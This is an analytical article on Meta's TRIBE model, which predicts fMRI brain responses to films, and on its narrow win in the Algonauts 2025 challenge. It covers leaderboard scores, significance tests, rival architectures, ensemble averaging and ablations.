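With 980 million weights, TRIBE could easily memorise noise. The training recordings contain about 630 million measured values (157,000 images × 1,000 parcels × 4 people), so there are more weights than values to fit, and neighbouring values resemble one another. TRIBE's base settings include no penalty on large weights like the one in ridge regression. They also leave out ordinary dropout, a common technique in which random numbers inside the network become zero during training. The protection has to come from elsewhere:

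- **Early stopping** ends training when the correlation on the held-out sessions stops improving, before the model has had time to memorise much more noise. In TRIBE v2 the team waits three passes for an improvement.
- **Stochastic weight averaging** takes the weights as they stood at the end of several late passes and averages them into one model. The separate sets of weights each reflect the accidents of the most recent batches, and averaging smooths some of these out. The result is still a single model, unlike an ensemble, which averages the predictions of many.
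- **Modality dropout** hides whole streams from the model during training.

### Modality dropout and the silent film

During training, modality dropout randomly sets all the numbers in one or two of the three streams to zero. Each stream has a base probability of 0.2 of being zeroed, and at least one is always kept. If the program draws again whenever all three would be zeroed, the model receives all three streams about 52% of the time, two about 39% of the time and one about 10% of the time.

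This makes the model less likely to rely too heavily on one modality, since that modality may be missing from the next batch. It also prepares the model for films that actually lack a modality.

*The Pawnshop*, the Chaplin comedy in the test, is such a film. It has no transcript, so its text stream consists entirely of zeros. A TRIBE model received the same input many times in training, whenever the program removed the text, and learned to make predictions from the other streams. Without that training, 149 seconds of zeros might produce unpredictable output.

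But when the program removes the transcript of a *Friends* scene, the actors are still talking, and the brain recording still contains the viewer's response to their speech. The model learns to predict that response from the voices and the pictures. Modality dropout therefore trains the model to work without a transcript, but it teaches the model much less about how the brain responds when nobody speaks. The model has to learn that from the quieter stretches of its training films. This may be one reason for TRIBE's low score on *The Pawnshop*, which has no speech.

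## What did TRIBE score, and how close was the contest?

TRIBE won the Algonauts 2025 challenge with an average correlation of 0.2146 on the six new films and programmes. It beat the runner-up, which scored 0.2096, by 0.0050, or about 2.4%. The top five scores were all within 0.0091 of each other.

| Person | TRIBE (Meta) | NCG | SDA | MedARC | CVIU-UARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 1 | 0.2381 | 0.2353 | 0.2233 | 0.2295 | 0.2306 |
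| Subject 2 | 0.2105 | 0.2046 | 0.2072 | 0.2003 | 0.2010 |
| Subject 3 | 0.2377 | 0.2268 | 0.2271 | 0.2300 | 0.2240 |
| Subject 5 | 0.1720 | 0.1718 | 0.1798 | 0.1743 | 0.1662 |
| **Final score** | **0.2146** | **0.2096** | **0.2094** | **0.2085** | **0.2055** |

NCG and SDA are separate teams, both at the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences in Leipzig. NCG's entry is the VIBE model of Schad and colleagues. *Multimodal Recurrent Ensembles for Predicting Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies (Algonauts 2025)* (Eren, Kucukahmetler and Scherf, 2025) describes SDA's entry. MedARC is the Medical AI Research Center, and CVIU-UARK is a computer vision laboratory at the University of Arkansas.

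Scores dropped quickly after fifth place. According to Scotti and Tripathy, who were on the MedARC team, the sixth-placed team scored 0.1987. Scholz and colleagues came tenth with 0.1496. The organisers' linear baseline scored 0.0895, and each of the top six teams scored more than twice that.

Meta's team submitted its winning entry on 10 July, three days before the deadline. The teams that placed second to sixth submitted theirs on 12 July.

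### Scores for each person

TRIBE had the highest score for three of the four subjects. It led the next best team by 0.0028 on subject 1 (NCG), 0.0033 on subject 2 (SDA) and 0.0077 on subject 3 (MedARC).

On subject 5, TRIBE came third, behind SDA and MedARC and only 0.0002 ahead of NCG. All five teams had their lowest score on this subject, whom Eren and colleagues call the most challenging participant. SDA beat TRIBE by 0.0078 on subject 5, slightly more than TRIBE's largest lead on any other subject. SDA's scores also varied the least across subjects.

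SDA also had the highest correlation in a single parcel, averaging 0.63 over the four people, compared with 0.60 for the nearest rival. This hardly affects the ranking, since a lead of 0.03 in one of 1,000 parcels adds only 0.00003 to the final score.

### Scores for each film

d'Ascoli and colleagues also give TRIBE's score for each film and person. The first row is the earlier test on *Friends*, which did not count towards the final score.

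| Material | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 3 | Subject 5 | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends* season 7 | 0.3419 | 0.3239 | 0.3346 | 0.2775 | 0.3195 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.2765 | 0.2611 | 0.2431 | 0.2610 | 0.2604 |
| *Princess Mononoke* | 0.2816 | 0.2507 | 0.2851 | 0.1623 | 0.2449 |
| *Passe-partout* | 0.2763 | 0.2587 | 0.2370 | 0.1573 | 0.2323 |
| *World of Tomorrow* | 0.2210 | 0.1606 | 0.2196 | 0.1686 | 0.1924 |
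| *Planet Earth* | 0.1483 | 0.2029 | 0.2331 | 0.1699 | 0.1886 |
| *The Pawnshop* (Chaplin) | 0.2249 | 0.1289 | 0.2080 | 0.1128 | 0.1686 |

The final score is the plain average of the six films:

$$\frac{0.2604+0.2449+0.2323+0.1924+0.1886+0.1686}{6} = 0.2145$$

This matches the official 0.2146 apart from rounding.

TRIBE's scores on its best and worst films differ by 0.092, more than 18 times its lead over NCG. Even on *Pulp Fiction*, the film most like the training data, it scored 18% lower than on *Friends*. This is unsurprising, since *Friends* made up most of that data.

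d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the scores on cartoons, wildlife documentaries and silent films as robust. They are well above zero, and each is about twice the baseline's average over the six films. But the Chaplin score is only about half of TRIBE's score on *Friends*. "Cartoons" is also too broad a category to explain much. *Princess Mononoke* came second of the six and *World of Tomorrow* fourth, although both are animated, so the style of drawing or storytelling may matter more than animation as such.

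The ranking of the films by score also differs between people. The Chaplin film was the hardest to predict for three of them, but for subject 1 it was *Planet Earth*, by a wide margin. Subject 5's score on *Pulp Fiction* was practically the same as subject 2's and higher than subject 3's, but it was more than a third lower on each of the other films. d'Ascoli and colleagues do not explain these differences. A viewer who was drowsy or bored during one film might have responded to it less, and one who moved more in the scanner would have produced noisier recordings. With one score per person and film, we cannot separate such causes from a weakness in the model.

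TRIBE did not have the best score on every film. On the Chaplin comedy, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues averaged 0.180 with the MedARC model that left out the text-only language network. That was higher than any of the top three teams scored, and the model beat TRIBE on three of the four people. But an advantage of 0.012 on one film adds only 0.002 to the final score, and TRIBE more than made up for it on the other films.

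### The first phase had a different winner

On *Friends* season 7, the test for the six-month model building phase, NCG came first with 0.3198, practically tied with TRIBE at 0.3195. On the new films, TRIBE led by a larger but still small 0.0050.

Both models lost about a third of their score in moving from *Friends* to the new films, a smaller share than the baseline lost.

| Model | *Friends* season 7 | Six new films | Fall |
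|---|---|---|---|
| TRIBE | 0.3195 | 0.2146 | 33% |
| NCG | 0.3198 | 0.2096 | 34% |
| Baseline | 0.2033 | 0.0895 | 56% |

TRIBE therefore performed much better than the baseline on new material in percentage terms, but the difference is less impressive in absolute terms. TRIBE beat the baseline by nearly the same amount on *Friends* (0.116) and the new films (0.125). Its score was 1.6 times the baseline's on *Friends* and 2.4 times on the new films, mainly because the baseline scored much lower on the films.

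### Was it a "significant margin"?

D'Ascoli and colleagues write in the abstract of the TRIBE paper that the model won "with a significant margin over competitors", and they kept the phrase in the 2026 conference version. In the results section, they call the margin substantial because the gap between first and second place is larger than the gap between second and fifth.

TRIBE led second place by 0.0050, more than the 0.0041 between second and fifth. But this comparison depends on stopping at fifth place. Sixth place was 0.0068 behind fifth, a larger gap than TRIBE's lead, and 0.0110 behind second. The comparison shows only that four teams finished very close together, with TRIBE a little ahead of them.

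d'Ascoli and colleagues report no test of whether TRIBE's lead was statistically significant, meaning too large to be a plausible result of chance. The prize didn't require one, since the rules rewarded the highest score on these recordings and TRIBE had it. A test does matter for the broader claim that TRIBE is the better model, and so would probably also win with other viewers and other films.

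One way to judge TRIBE's lead is to compare it with the spread in scores between people. In the TRIBE v2 paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues add standard deviations to the leaderboard. TRIBE's is 0.031, about six times its lead, and the other four teams have standard deviations between 0.022 and 0.029.

This makes the lead look tiny, but it is not quite a fair comparison. Much of the spread comes from subject 5, who lowered every team's average. What matters for the ranking is whether TRIBE did better than its rivals on the same person. Its leads over NCG were 0.0028, 0.0059, 0.0109 and 0.0002. All four are positive, with an average of 0.0050 and a standard deviation of 0.0046. The usual test for paired data divides the average difference by its standard error:

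$$t = \frac{0.00495}{0.0046/\sqrt{4}} \approx 2.15$$

With only four people, this corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.12. In other words, if the two models were equally good for people in general, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 12% of the time. Researchers usually ask for less than 5%. The same calculation for the other teams gives:

| TRIBE compared with | Average lead | People on whom TRIBE was ahead | *p* |
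|---|---|---|---|
| NCG | 0.0050 | 4 of 4 | 0.12 |
| SDA | 0.0052 | 3 of 4 | 0.37 |
| MedARC | 0.0061 | 3 of 4 | 0.12 |
| CVIU-UARK | 0.0091 | 4 of 4 | 0.01 |

By this standard, only the lead over the fifth-placed team is significant. But a test on four people could easily miss a real difference.

TRIBE's first place does not depend on a single person, although subject 3 accounts for more than half of its lead over NCG. If we leave out any one of the four people and average the other three, TRIBE still comes first. Its smallest lead is 0.0020, when we leave out subject 1. The places behind it are much less stable, since NCG drops from second to fourth without subject 1.

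The choice of films is another source of chance, and a different six could have produced a different winner. A lead of 0.03 on one film would produce the whole winning margin, and TRIBE's scores varied from film to film by three times that lead. A better test would compare the teams on all 24 combinations of film and person, and check whether TRIBE still leads when films as well as people are left out.

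Scotti and Tripathy call TRIBE's leaderboard score noticeably better than the rest, but they also describe the top teams as "incredibly close". As members of the fourth-placed team, they have some interest in calling the contest close, but the scores support that view. NCG and MedARC reached 0.2125 and 0.2117 with improvements that came too late to count. Those scores would have cut TRIBE's lead to about 0.002.

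### Scores since the contest

Other models have since overtaken TRIBE on the public benchmark that the organisers kept open. On 10 November 2026, Zhang and colleagues led on the six films with a score of 0.2551. This is 0.041 higher than TRIBE's winning score, about eight times its margin of victory, though later entrants have had unlimited attempts at films they already knew.

The top three scores were again very close. Zhang and colleagues were 0.0018 ahead of the second entry and 0.0038 ahead of the third. They had the best score on subjects 2 and 5 and the second best on subjects 1 and 3.

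## Why did TRIBE win?

TRIBE probably won because Meta's team averaged the predictions of 1,000 varied models. The next three teams built very different models and finished with nearly equal scores. The few scores available for single models suggest that one TRIBE model would not have beaten its rivals' best single model.

### The rival designs

The top teams that published their methods all used pretrained networks to turn the films into embeddings, trained a model to predict the brain recordings from these embeddings, and averaged the predictions of several such models. They differed in which pretrained networks they used and how they combined the embeddings.

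VIBE, the runner-up from team NCG, is the most similar to TRIBE. Schad and colleagues took embeddings from six pretrained networks, twice as many as TRIBE, and added a seventh for the French programme. They gave their language network the whole transcript of a clip at once. They added an instruction above the transcript to focus on emotional content, and a line that usually named the film. TRIBE averages the embeddings from V-JEPA 2 over the whole picture, but VIBE keeps them on a three-by-three grid, so it has some information about where things are on the screen.

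VIBE then uses two transformers. One combines the pictures, sounds and words within each 1.49-second step, and the other connects different moments of the film. TRIBE uses a single, deeper transformer for both. Schad and colleagues also trained VIBE mainly to maximize correlation, the contest's metric, and added a small squared-error term to keep the size of the predictions realistic.

The VIBE team trained extra versions of its model for parcels in the visual cortex and for those in the default mode network, a set of regions that, among other things, helps people follow stories. These specialised models raised the score on *Friends* by 0.003 to 0.004, with most of the gain in the visual cortex.

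The SDA team (Eren and colleagues) came third with recurrent networks. Their model uses a separate recurrent network for each modality, which processes the film both forwards and backwards. It averages the three outputs, passes the result to another recurrent network and ends with a separate linear layer for each person. Combining the modalities with learned weights or attention worked no better than averaging. The team also tried a transformer but dropped it because it brought no meaningful gain. They concede that this choice may partly explain why they didn't come first.

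MedARC's model, which came fourth, is the simplest. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues reduced the embeddings from each of five pretrained networks to 192 numbers per brain image. A convolution then replaces each number with a weighted sum of its own values over 45 images, or about 67 seconds. The model adds the results for the five networks, and linear layers turn the total into a prediction for each parcel. Some of the linear layers' weights are shared by all four people, and others are specific to one person.

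Every step in MedARC's model is a weighted sum, so the model is linear. It has 3.5 million trainable weights, compared with 980 million in TRIBE, and trains in under two minutes on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

This does not mean that the brain's response is a sum of separate effects of sight and sound, because two of MedARC's five pretrained networks are multimodal. InternVL3 combines pictures with text, and Qwen2.5-Omni combines pictures, text and sound. These networks therefore do much of the nonlinear processing before MedARC's own model begins. TRIBE's three networks each handle one modality, so TRIBE has to learn from the brain recordings how the modalities interact.

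He and Leong, from the University of Chicago, came sixth with a sequence-to-sequence transformer, a design common in machine translation. Scotti and Tripathy explain that it predicts brain activity in order, using the film and the brain activity that came before. Unusually, the model learned to pick out the correct brain recording from among plausible wrong ones instead of fitting the signal directly. It did particularly well in the default mode network and in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain. But the contest scored how closely a prediction followed the signal in every parcel, and a model can learn to recognise the right recording without matching the signal in all parcels.

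| Model | Pretrained networks | Part trained on brain data | Models averaged | Weights in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIBE | 3 | One transformer | 1,000 | By validation score, for each parcel |
| VIBE (NCG) | 7 | Two transformers | 20 | Equal |
| SDA | 9 | Recurrent networks | 100 | Equal |
| MedARC | 5 | Convolution and linear layers | Best 5 of 49 for each parcel and person | Equal |

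### Did the architecture matter?

Scotti and Tripathy, who were on the MedARC team, argue that architecture "didn't really matter". The second-place entry used transformers, the third recurrent networks and the fourth a linear model, and their scores were within 0.0011 of each other. They attribute the ranking to how each team averaged its models, and say TRIBE won because its averaging was the most sophisticated.

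Close scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a leaderboard puts teams with similar scores next to each other, whatever the reasons for the scores. Further down the list, the Chicago transformer scored 0.0110 lower than VIBE. The teams also differed in several ways at once, so a better architecture may have made up for weaker embeddings. SDA, for example, almost matched VIBE even though it relied partly on BERT, a language network from 2018.

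Scotti and Tripathy also cite two improved scores from after the contest, 0.2117 and 0.2125, and attribute both to better averaging. They are right about the 0.2117, which MedARC reached by keeping the best 20 models for each parcel instead of the best 5. But they credit the 0.2125 to Eren and colleagues, when it belongs to VIBE, the model by Schad and colleagues. Schad and colleagues explain that they fixed minor bugs after the contest and added their best second-phase techniques to their first-phase model. The bug fixes probably explain the improvement on the new films, since the second-phase model already had those techniques.

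A fairer test of architecture would give every model the same embeddings. Bui, Vo and colleagues (2026) came close in *MultiFlow*, where they retrained TRIBE, VIBE and MedARC's model from the published code, using the same ten pretrained networks and the same training films. They trained each model once, without averaging, and compared them with two models of their own.

| Model, trained once on the same embeddings | Score on the six new films |
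|---|---|
| MultiFlow, average of five draws | 0.2080 |
| MedARC's linear model | 0.2054 |
| VIBE | 0.1968 |
| TRIBE | 0.1705 |
| MultiFlow's transformer with ordinary training | 0.1318 |

MultiFlow is a generative model that gradually turns random numbers into a possible brain response to the film, so each run, or draw, gives a slightly different prediction. The model in the last row uses the same transformer but predicts a single response directly, with squared error as the loss.

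The scores range from 0.13 to 0.21 even though every model had the same embeddings, so architecture and training method can matter a good deal. But greater complexity did not reliably help, since MedARC's linear model beat both rival transformers.

This comparison puts TRIBE at a disadvantage, and Bui and colleagues warn against treating its score as the best that the method can do. They describe TRIBE as averaging its modalities, which may work for three networks but blurs together ten very different ones. But d'Ascoli and colleagues' base setting joins the modalities end to end, and averaging was only one of the variations in their ensemble. Some of Bui and colleagues' other claims are also doubtful. They call MedARC's ensemble the strongest published one on the new films, though it came fourth, and they list VIBE at 0.3268 on *Friends*, whereas Schad and colleagues report 0.3225.

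In another comparison, from the MIRAGE paper, Gocke and colleagues scored 0.134 on the new films with ridge regression and 0.195 with a transformer much like TRIBE's, using the same multimodal network, Qwen3-Omni, for both. But a model doesn't need a transformer to score well. MedARC's default model, which is linear like ridge regression, scored 0.203.

The two linear models also used different pretrained networks. Gocke and colleagues' ridge regression made each prediction from about 7 seconds of film, or five brain images' worth, and they fitted it to each person separately. MedARC's convolution covers 67 seconds, and the team trained it on all four people together. You therefore can't tell much about how well a model will do from whether it is linear. Several architectures can work about equally well if the team sets them up carefully, which is a weaker claim than Scotti and Tripathy's.

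### Why averaging raises the score

Two models trained on the same data make partly different errors. One may overestimate the brain's response to a scene and the other underestimate it, perhaps only because they started from different random weights. Averaging their predictions cancels some of these errors and keeps what the models agree on.

A simple case shows how much there is to gain. Suppose that *M* models all have predictions with a standard deviation of 1, that each prediction correlates with the measured signal at *r*, and that any two predictions correlate with each other at *c*. The average of the predictions then has a variance of

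$$\frac{1+(M-1)c}{M}$$

This is less than 1 whenever the models disagree at all. The average varies with the measured signal just as much as a single prediction does, so dividing by its smaller standard deviation gives a higher correlation:

$$r_M = r\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{1+(M-1)c}}$$

With *r* = 0.20, this gives the following scores:

| Models averaged | Predictions correlate at 0.9 | Predictions correlate at 0.8 |
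|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.209 | 0.218 |
| 20 | 0.210 | 0.222 |
| 100 | 0.211 | 0.223 |
| 1,000 | 0.211 | 0.224 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few models. Going from 20 models to 1,000 adds only about 0.001, while making the models less alike adds more than 0.01. A team should therefore gain more by varying its models than by adding more of them, as long as the varied models are about equally good.

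The results for VIBE fit this pattern. Schad and colleagues averaged models that differed only in their initial random weights and the order of the training data, and they call this the most effective way they found to improve VIBE. It raised the score on *Friends* by 0.011 to 0.012, but going beyond 20 models brought only marginal further gains.

Eren and colleagues tried to get more variety by training five versions of their model with different losses, types of recurrent unit and training schemes. They ran each version 20 times. On films held out from the training data, the versions scored 0.264 or 0.265 and the whole ensemble scored 0.270, a gain of about 2%.

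They also found that gradually changing the learning rate during training made single models substantially better but the ensemble worse. So they kept the rate fixed and fairly high, which they think made the models more varied.

### How TRIBE averaged its models

Meta's team built variety into TRIBE on a larger scale. For each of the 1,000 models, d'Ascoli and colleagues drew the settings at random from a list of options, along with new initial weights and a new order for the training data. The options included:

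- four losses, one of them correlation
- three rates of modality dropout, including none
- several ways of choosing and combining the layers of the pretrained networks
- joining the modalities end to end or averaging them
- using the subject embedding or leaving it out

The options give 768 combinations. Some of these are probably worse than the base settings, but a somewhat worse model can still be useful if its errors differ from those of the others.

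The team then weighted the models separately for each parcel. If $r_{k,p}$ is the correlation that model *k* achieved in parcel *p* on the held-out training sessions, its weight in that parcel is

$$w_{k,p} = \frac{\exp(r_{k,p}/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000}\exp(r_{j,p}/T)}$$

This function is called a softmax, and *T* is its temperature, which the team set to 0.3. The weights in each parcel add up to 1. A very low temperature gives almost all the weight to the best model, and a very high one gives every model nearly the same weight. Because each parcel has its own weights, a model that predicts the auditory cortex well and the visual cortex badly can get more weight in auditory parcels than in visual ones.

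Take two models that score 0.30 and 0.25 in a parcel. Dividing by 0.3 gives 1 and 0.833, and the exponentials of these are 2.72 and 2.30. The weights are therefore

$$\frac{2.72}{2.72+2.30} \approx 0.54 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2.30}{2.72+2.30} \approx 0.46$$

A plain average would give each model 0.50, so the better model gains very little. Even a model that scored half as much as the best one (0.15 against 0.30) would get 61% as much weight. With a temperature of 0.01, the model that scored 0.30 would get more than 99% of the weight in the two-model example.

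The weights would have been much more uneven if the team had rescaled the scores before applying the softmax. For example, rescaling the scores in each parcel to a standard deviation of 1 would give a model one standard deviation above the average 28 times as much weight as an average model. D'Ascoli and colleagues do not mention rescaling. Gocke and colleagues later used the same method for MIRAGE, also with a temperature of 0.3, and their formula uses the raw correlations.

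If TRIBE's scores were not rescaled either, its ensemble was close to a plain average, and the weighting that Scotti and Tripathy single out probably contributed little. Similarly, Schad and colleagues tried weighting their models by correlation, as well as two methods that train a further model to combine the predictions, and none beat a plain average. However, their models differed only in their random starting point, so they were probably about equally good, which left little for weighting to improve. TRIBE's models were more varied, and d'Ascoli and colleagues do not report how the ensemble would have scored with equal weights.

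Mild weighting may even have helped TRIBE. The held-out sessions came from the training material, which was mostly *Friends*, and the best model for a parcel on *Friends* may not be the best on a Japanese cartoon. MedARC was much more selective, using only the 5 best of 49 models for each parcel in each person. When Torrico Villanueva and colleagues kept 20 instead, their score on the new films rose from 0.2085 to 0.2117.

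### How good is one TRIBE model?

The July 2025 paper doesn't give a single TRIBE model's score on the six new films. Bui and colleagues reported 0.1705, but they used different embeddings. The best available figure is 0.196, from Gocke and colleagues. The single model scored 0.015 to 0.024 lower than the ensemble for each of the four people.

| Model | One model | Averaged | What the average contains |
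|---|---|---|---|
| TRIBE | 0.196 | 0.2146 | 1,000 models |
| MedARC, contest entry | 0.203 | 0.2085 | Best 5 of 49 for each parcel and person |
| MedARC, after the deadline | 0.203 | 0.2117 | Best 20 of 49 for each parcel and person |
| MultiFlow | 0.198 | 0.2080 | Five draws from one model |
| MIRAGE | 0.217 | 0.227 | 15 models |

If a single TRIBE model would have scored about 0.196, averaging added 0.019, nearly four times TRIBE's lead over VIBE. That score is lower than that of MedARC's default model, which would have come fifth if MedARC had entered it instead of its ensemble. This is the best evidence for Scotti and Tripathy's view that averaging decided the winner, but it isn't conclusive, because the 0.196 figure comes from another laboratory and Meta's team may have had better single models.

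MedARC gained less from averaging than TRIBE seems to have, though the exact gain is unclear. The team reports a gain of 0.011 over the best single model in its ensemble, which implies that model scored about 0.198. But MedARC's default model scored 0.203 on the same films, only 0.006 below the submitted ensemble. The team trained the default model and the ensemble on different sets of films, which may explain the difference.

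The formula above gives a rough idea of why. For averaging to raise TRIBE's score from 0.196 to 0.2146, the predictions of any two of its models would have to correlate at about 0.83. The same calculation gives 0.91 for MIRAGE's 15 models. Both figures assume that the models in an ensemble are equally good, which is not quite true. Still, they suggest that TRIBE's models were unusually varied, as one would expect from their random settings.

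All this variety took a lot of computing time. At 24 hours per model, training 1,000 models on a single V100 chip would take 24,000 hours, or almost three years. Schad and colleagues needed 60 hours on the faster A100 to reproduce VIBE. MedARC's 49 models would take less than two hours in total on an H100 if they all trained as quickly as the default one. More computing time might not have helped VIBE much, since its gains had almost stopped at 20 models. To benefit from hundreds more, the team would probably have had to vary the design as well.

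Scotti and Tripathy also give some credit to modality dropout, which they suggest was especially useful for the silent Chaplin film. It may have helped TRIBE there, but MedARC did slightly better on that film even though it used a dummy transcript.

### Models that have overtaken TRIBE

In May 2026, MIRAGE, from the Swiss university EPFL, matched TRIBE's ensemble with a single model. Gocke and colleagues report a score of 0.217 for the single model and 0.227 for an ensemble that averages 15 models. The single model scored 0.244, 0.210, 0.235 and 0.179 on subjects 1, 2, 3 and 5. It did better than TRIBE's ensemble on subjects 1 and 5, about the same on subject 2 and slightly worse on subject 3. The 15-model ensemble beat TRIBE's on all four.

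The part of MIRAGE that learns from brain data is much like TRIBE's. Its transformer has the same width and the same number of layers and attention heads. Like TRIBE, it also processes 149 seconds of film at a time, uses modality dropout and trains on squared error. The main changes come before the transformer, where MIRAGE replaces TRIBE's three specialised networks with Qwen3-Omni and learns which of Qwen3-Omni's layers to use.

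Gocke and colleagues made these changes one at a time and measured the effect on the new films:

| Embeddings for the transformer | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni processes each modality separately, fixed groups of layers | 0.174 |
| Qwen3-Omni combines the modalities, fixed groups of layers | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-Omni combines the modalities, learned choice of layers | 0.217 |

Each change added about 0.02, roughly as much as averaging 1,000 models seems to have added to TRIBE. MIRAGE also took far less compute to train. Computing the embeddings takes around 700 chip-hours, and one training run then takes about four hours.

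Gocke and colleagues' results partly support d'Ascoli and colleagues' decision in 2025 to use specialised networks. When the multimodal network Qwen3-Omni processed each modality separately, its embeddings gave a lower score than the 0.196 that Gocke and colleagues list for a single TRIBE model. Its embeddings gave a higher score only when it combined the modalities and MIRAGE could choose among its layers. Gocke and colleagues tested only Qwen networks, so other multimodal networks might not bring the same gain.

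Teams in the 2025 contest had mixed results with Qwen2.5-Omni, an earlier network from the same family. It was the most useful of MedARC's five networks. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues scored 0.276 on a held-out season of *Friends* with its embeddings alone, and 0.304 with all five networks. Schad and colleagues gave a small version of it the pictures and sound but no text, and reached about 0.26 on season 7 with the embeddings from one of its layers. But adding Qwen2.5-Omni to VIBE's specialised networks made almost no difference on *Friends* and helped only slightly on the new films.

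The entry that led the public leaderboard in November 2026 also relies on multimodal networks and scores 0.028 higher than MIRAGE's ensemble. Zhang and colleagues built it as a mixture of several encoding models, or experts, organised around seven large networks of brain regions. This extends the idea behind VIBE's separate models for the visual cortex and the default mode network. They also cite work in which small trainable additions to a multimodal network raised scores further, whereas TRIBE leaves its pretrained networks unchanged.

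It isn't clear how much of this lead comes from better embeddings and how much from combining experts. A mixture also gives its developers more weights to adjust, so some of the lead may come from fitting these six films more closely.

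## Which parts of the design mattered?

TRIBE's encoding score fell from 0.31 to 0.23 without its transformer, and reached at most 0.25 with only one modality. Training a separate model for each person lowered the score much less. These results come from ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one part of a model and measure how far the score falls.

| Version of TRIBE | Encoding score |
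|---|---|
| Full model: text, audio and video | 0.31 |
| Text and video | 0.30 |
| Video only | 0.25 |
| Audio only | 0.24 |
| Text only | 0.22 |
| Three modalities, a separate model for each person | 0.29 |
| Three modalities, no transformer | 0.23 |

d'Ascoli and colleagues trained each version afresh and scored it on held-out recordings. These come from the same material as the training data, mostly *Friends*, so a part that matters little here could matter more on unfamiliar films. The scores also have only two decimals, so a difference of 0.01 could be anything from almost nothing to almost 0.02.

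The July 2025 paper has no ablation of modality dropout, which hides whole streams during training, so we don't know how much it contributed.

### What does the transformer add?

The transformer combines its inputs nonlinearly, so the effect of a voice can depend on the picture, and it mixes information from different moments of the film. It also contains more than 97% of the model's trainable weights. Removing it takes all of this away at once, so it is unclear which of these changes caused the fall to 0.23.

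The paper doesn't specify what, if anything, replaced the transformer. If nothing did, the model would predict each brain image from about a second and a half of embeddings. The team's five-second shift of the brain data would still roughly correct for the delay in blood flow. But the BOLD response to an event lasts many seconds, so each image reflects a longer stretch of film than those embeddings cover.

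MedARC's linear model mixes information over time with a convolution instead of a transformer. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues varied the convolution's width, which shows how much this mixing can help.

| Brain images mixed | Length of film | *Friends* season 6 | *Hidden Figures* | *Life* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no convolution) | 1.5 s | 0.200 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| 9 | 13 s | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.177 |
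| 17 | 25 s | 0.291 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| 45 | 67 s | 0.304 | 0.252 | 0.192 |
| 65 | 97 s | 0.303 | 0.251 | 0.192 |

On *Friends*, the score rose by 0.104, more than TRIBE lost without its transformer, and the model stayed linear. Most of the gain came with the first nine images. Part of that came from correcting for the delay in blood flow, which MedARC's model cannot do without a convolution. Going from 9 images to 45 added another 0.022, although nine images span 13 seconds, which already covers most of the BOLD response to a brief event. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues conclude that long context itself helps.

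Much of TRIBE's drop in performance may come from losing temporal context rather than nonlinearity. With 45 images, MedARC's linear model came close to the full TRIBE model's 0.31. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different held-out recordings and two of MedARC's pretrained networks already combine modalities nonlinearly.

The results for MIRAGE, whose transformer is much like TRIBE's, have the same ambiguity. Gocke and colleagues fitted a linear map from each of four successive stages of the model to the brain data and tested it on season 6 of *Friends*. The raw embeddings scored 0.227, and the learned choice of layers raised this to 0.253. The transformer's output scored 0.305, the largest gain, and the complete model reached 0.322. But at the early stages the linear map had only about seven seconds of embeddings to work with, while each time step of the transformer's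 output can contain information from a 149-second window. The transformer's gain of 0.052 could therefore come from nonlinearity, longer context or both.

The same problem affects Gocke and colleagues' account of where MIRAGE helps most. It beat their linear baseline by about 0.13 in the visual network and 0.12 in the dorsal attention network, which helps direct attention to things in view, but by only about 0.04 in the limbic network. They suggest that nonlinear integration of the modalities probably helps most in the regions with large gains, but longer context could produce the same pattern.

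Two more versions of TRIBE would distinguish between the explanations. One would replace the transformer with a wide linear convolution, which keeps the context but removes the nonlinearity. The other would keep the nonlinear layers but process each time step separately. d'Ascoli and colleagues tested something closer to the first version when they compared TRIBE v2 with a linear baseline that has a convolution over nine images. TRIBE v2 beat the baseline, but MedARC's model gained its last 0.022 only when its convolution covered more than nine images.

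Schad and colleagues also tried building in the delay by hand, smoothing VIBE's predictions with the haemodynamic response function, a standard curve for how the BOLD signal rises and fades after an event. This lowered the score, as did a convolution with learned weights at the same point. They concluded that VIBE's transformer learned the time course better by itself.

Access to later parts of the film improved scores only slightly. Because viewers anticipate what comes next, Schad and colleagues let VIBE use future moments as well as past ones, and its correlation rose by about 0.002. MedARC's model scored 0.304 with an ordinary convolution and 0.301 with one restricted to the past. These gains may not reflect anticipation, since later scenes could also help by clarifying earlier ones. TRIBE can also use later moments, and if it resembles these two models, only a small part of its score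 depends on them.

The size of the representation also mattered little in MedARC's model. The model still scored 0.298 on season 6 when it used 32 numbers per brain image instead of 192. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues infer that most of the predictable activity varies along a fairly small number of dimensions. TRIBE is therefore unlikely to have needed its transformer mainly for its large number of weights.

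### Training on four people together

TRIBE scored 0.31 when all four people shared one model and 0.29 when each had their own. MedARC found a similar benefit with its linear model:

| MedARC's model | *Friends* season 6 | *Hidden Figures* | *Life* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on each person separately | 0.294 | 0.243 | 0.179 |
| Trained on all four together | 0.304 | 0.252 | 0.192 |

The benefit therefore doesn't depend on a transformer. All four people watched the same films, so the other three add more measurements of the response to each scene, not a wider choice of films. Noise in one person's recording is mostly unrelated to noise in another's, so a shared model is more likely to find the part of the response that the film caused.

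Giving each person a separate output layer still improves predictions. When MedARC used a single output layer for everyone, its score on season 6 fell from 0.304 to 0.273. Eren and colleagues' recurrent model also did worse with a shared output layer. But MedARC's model kept 90% of its score with the shared layer, so most of what it can predict in one person's brain is common to all four participants.

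### What each modality adds

Models using any two modalities scored much higher than models using one, but adding the third helped little. Audio alone scored higher than text alone, yet adding audio to text and video raised the score by only about 0.01, probably because the transcript already contains the dialogue from the soundtrack.

An average over 1,000 parcels can also hide a large local effect. If audio raised the correlation by 0.10 in 100 parcels near the auditory cortex and did nothing elsewhere, the encoding score would rise by just 0.01.

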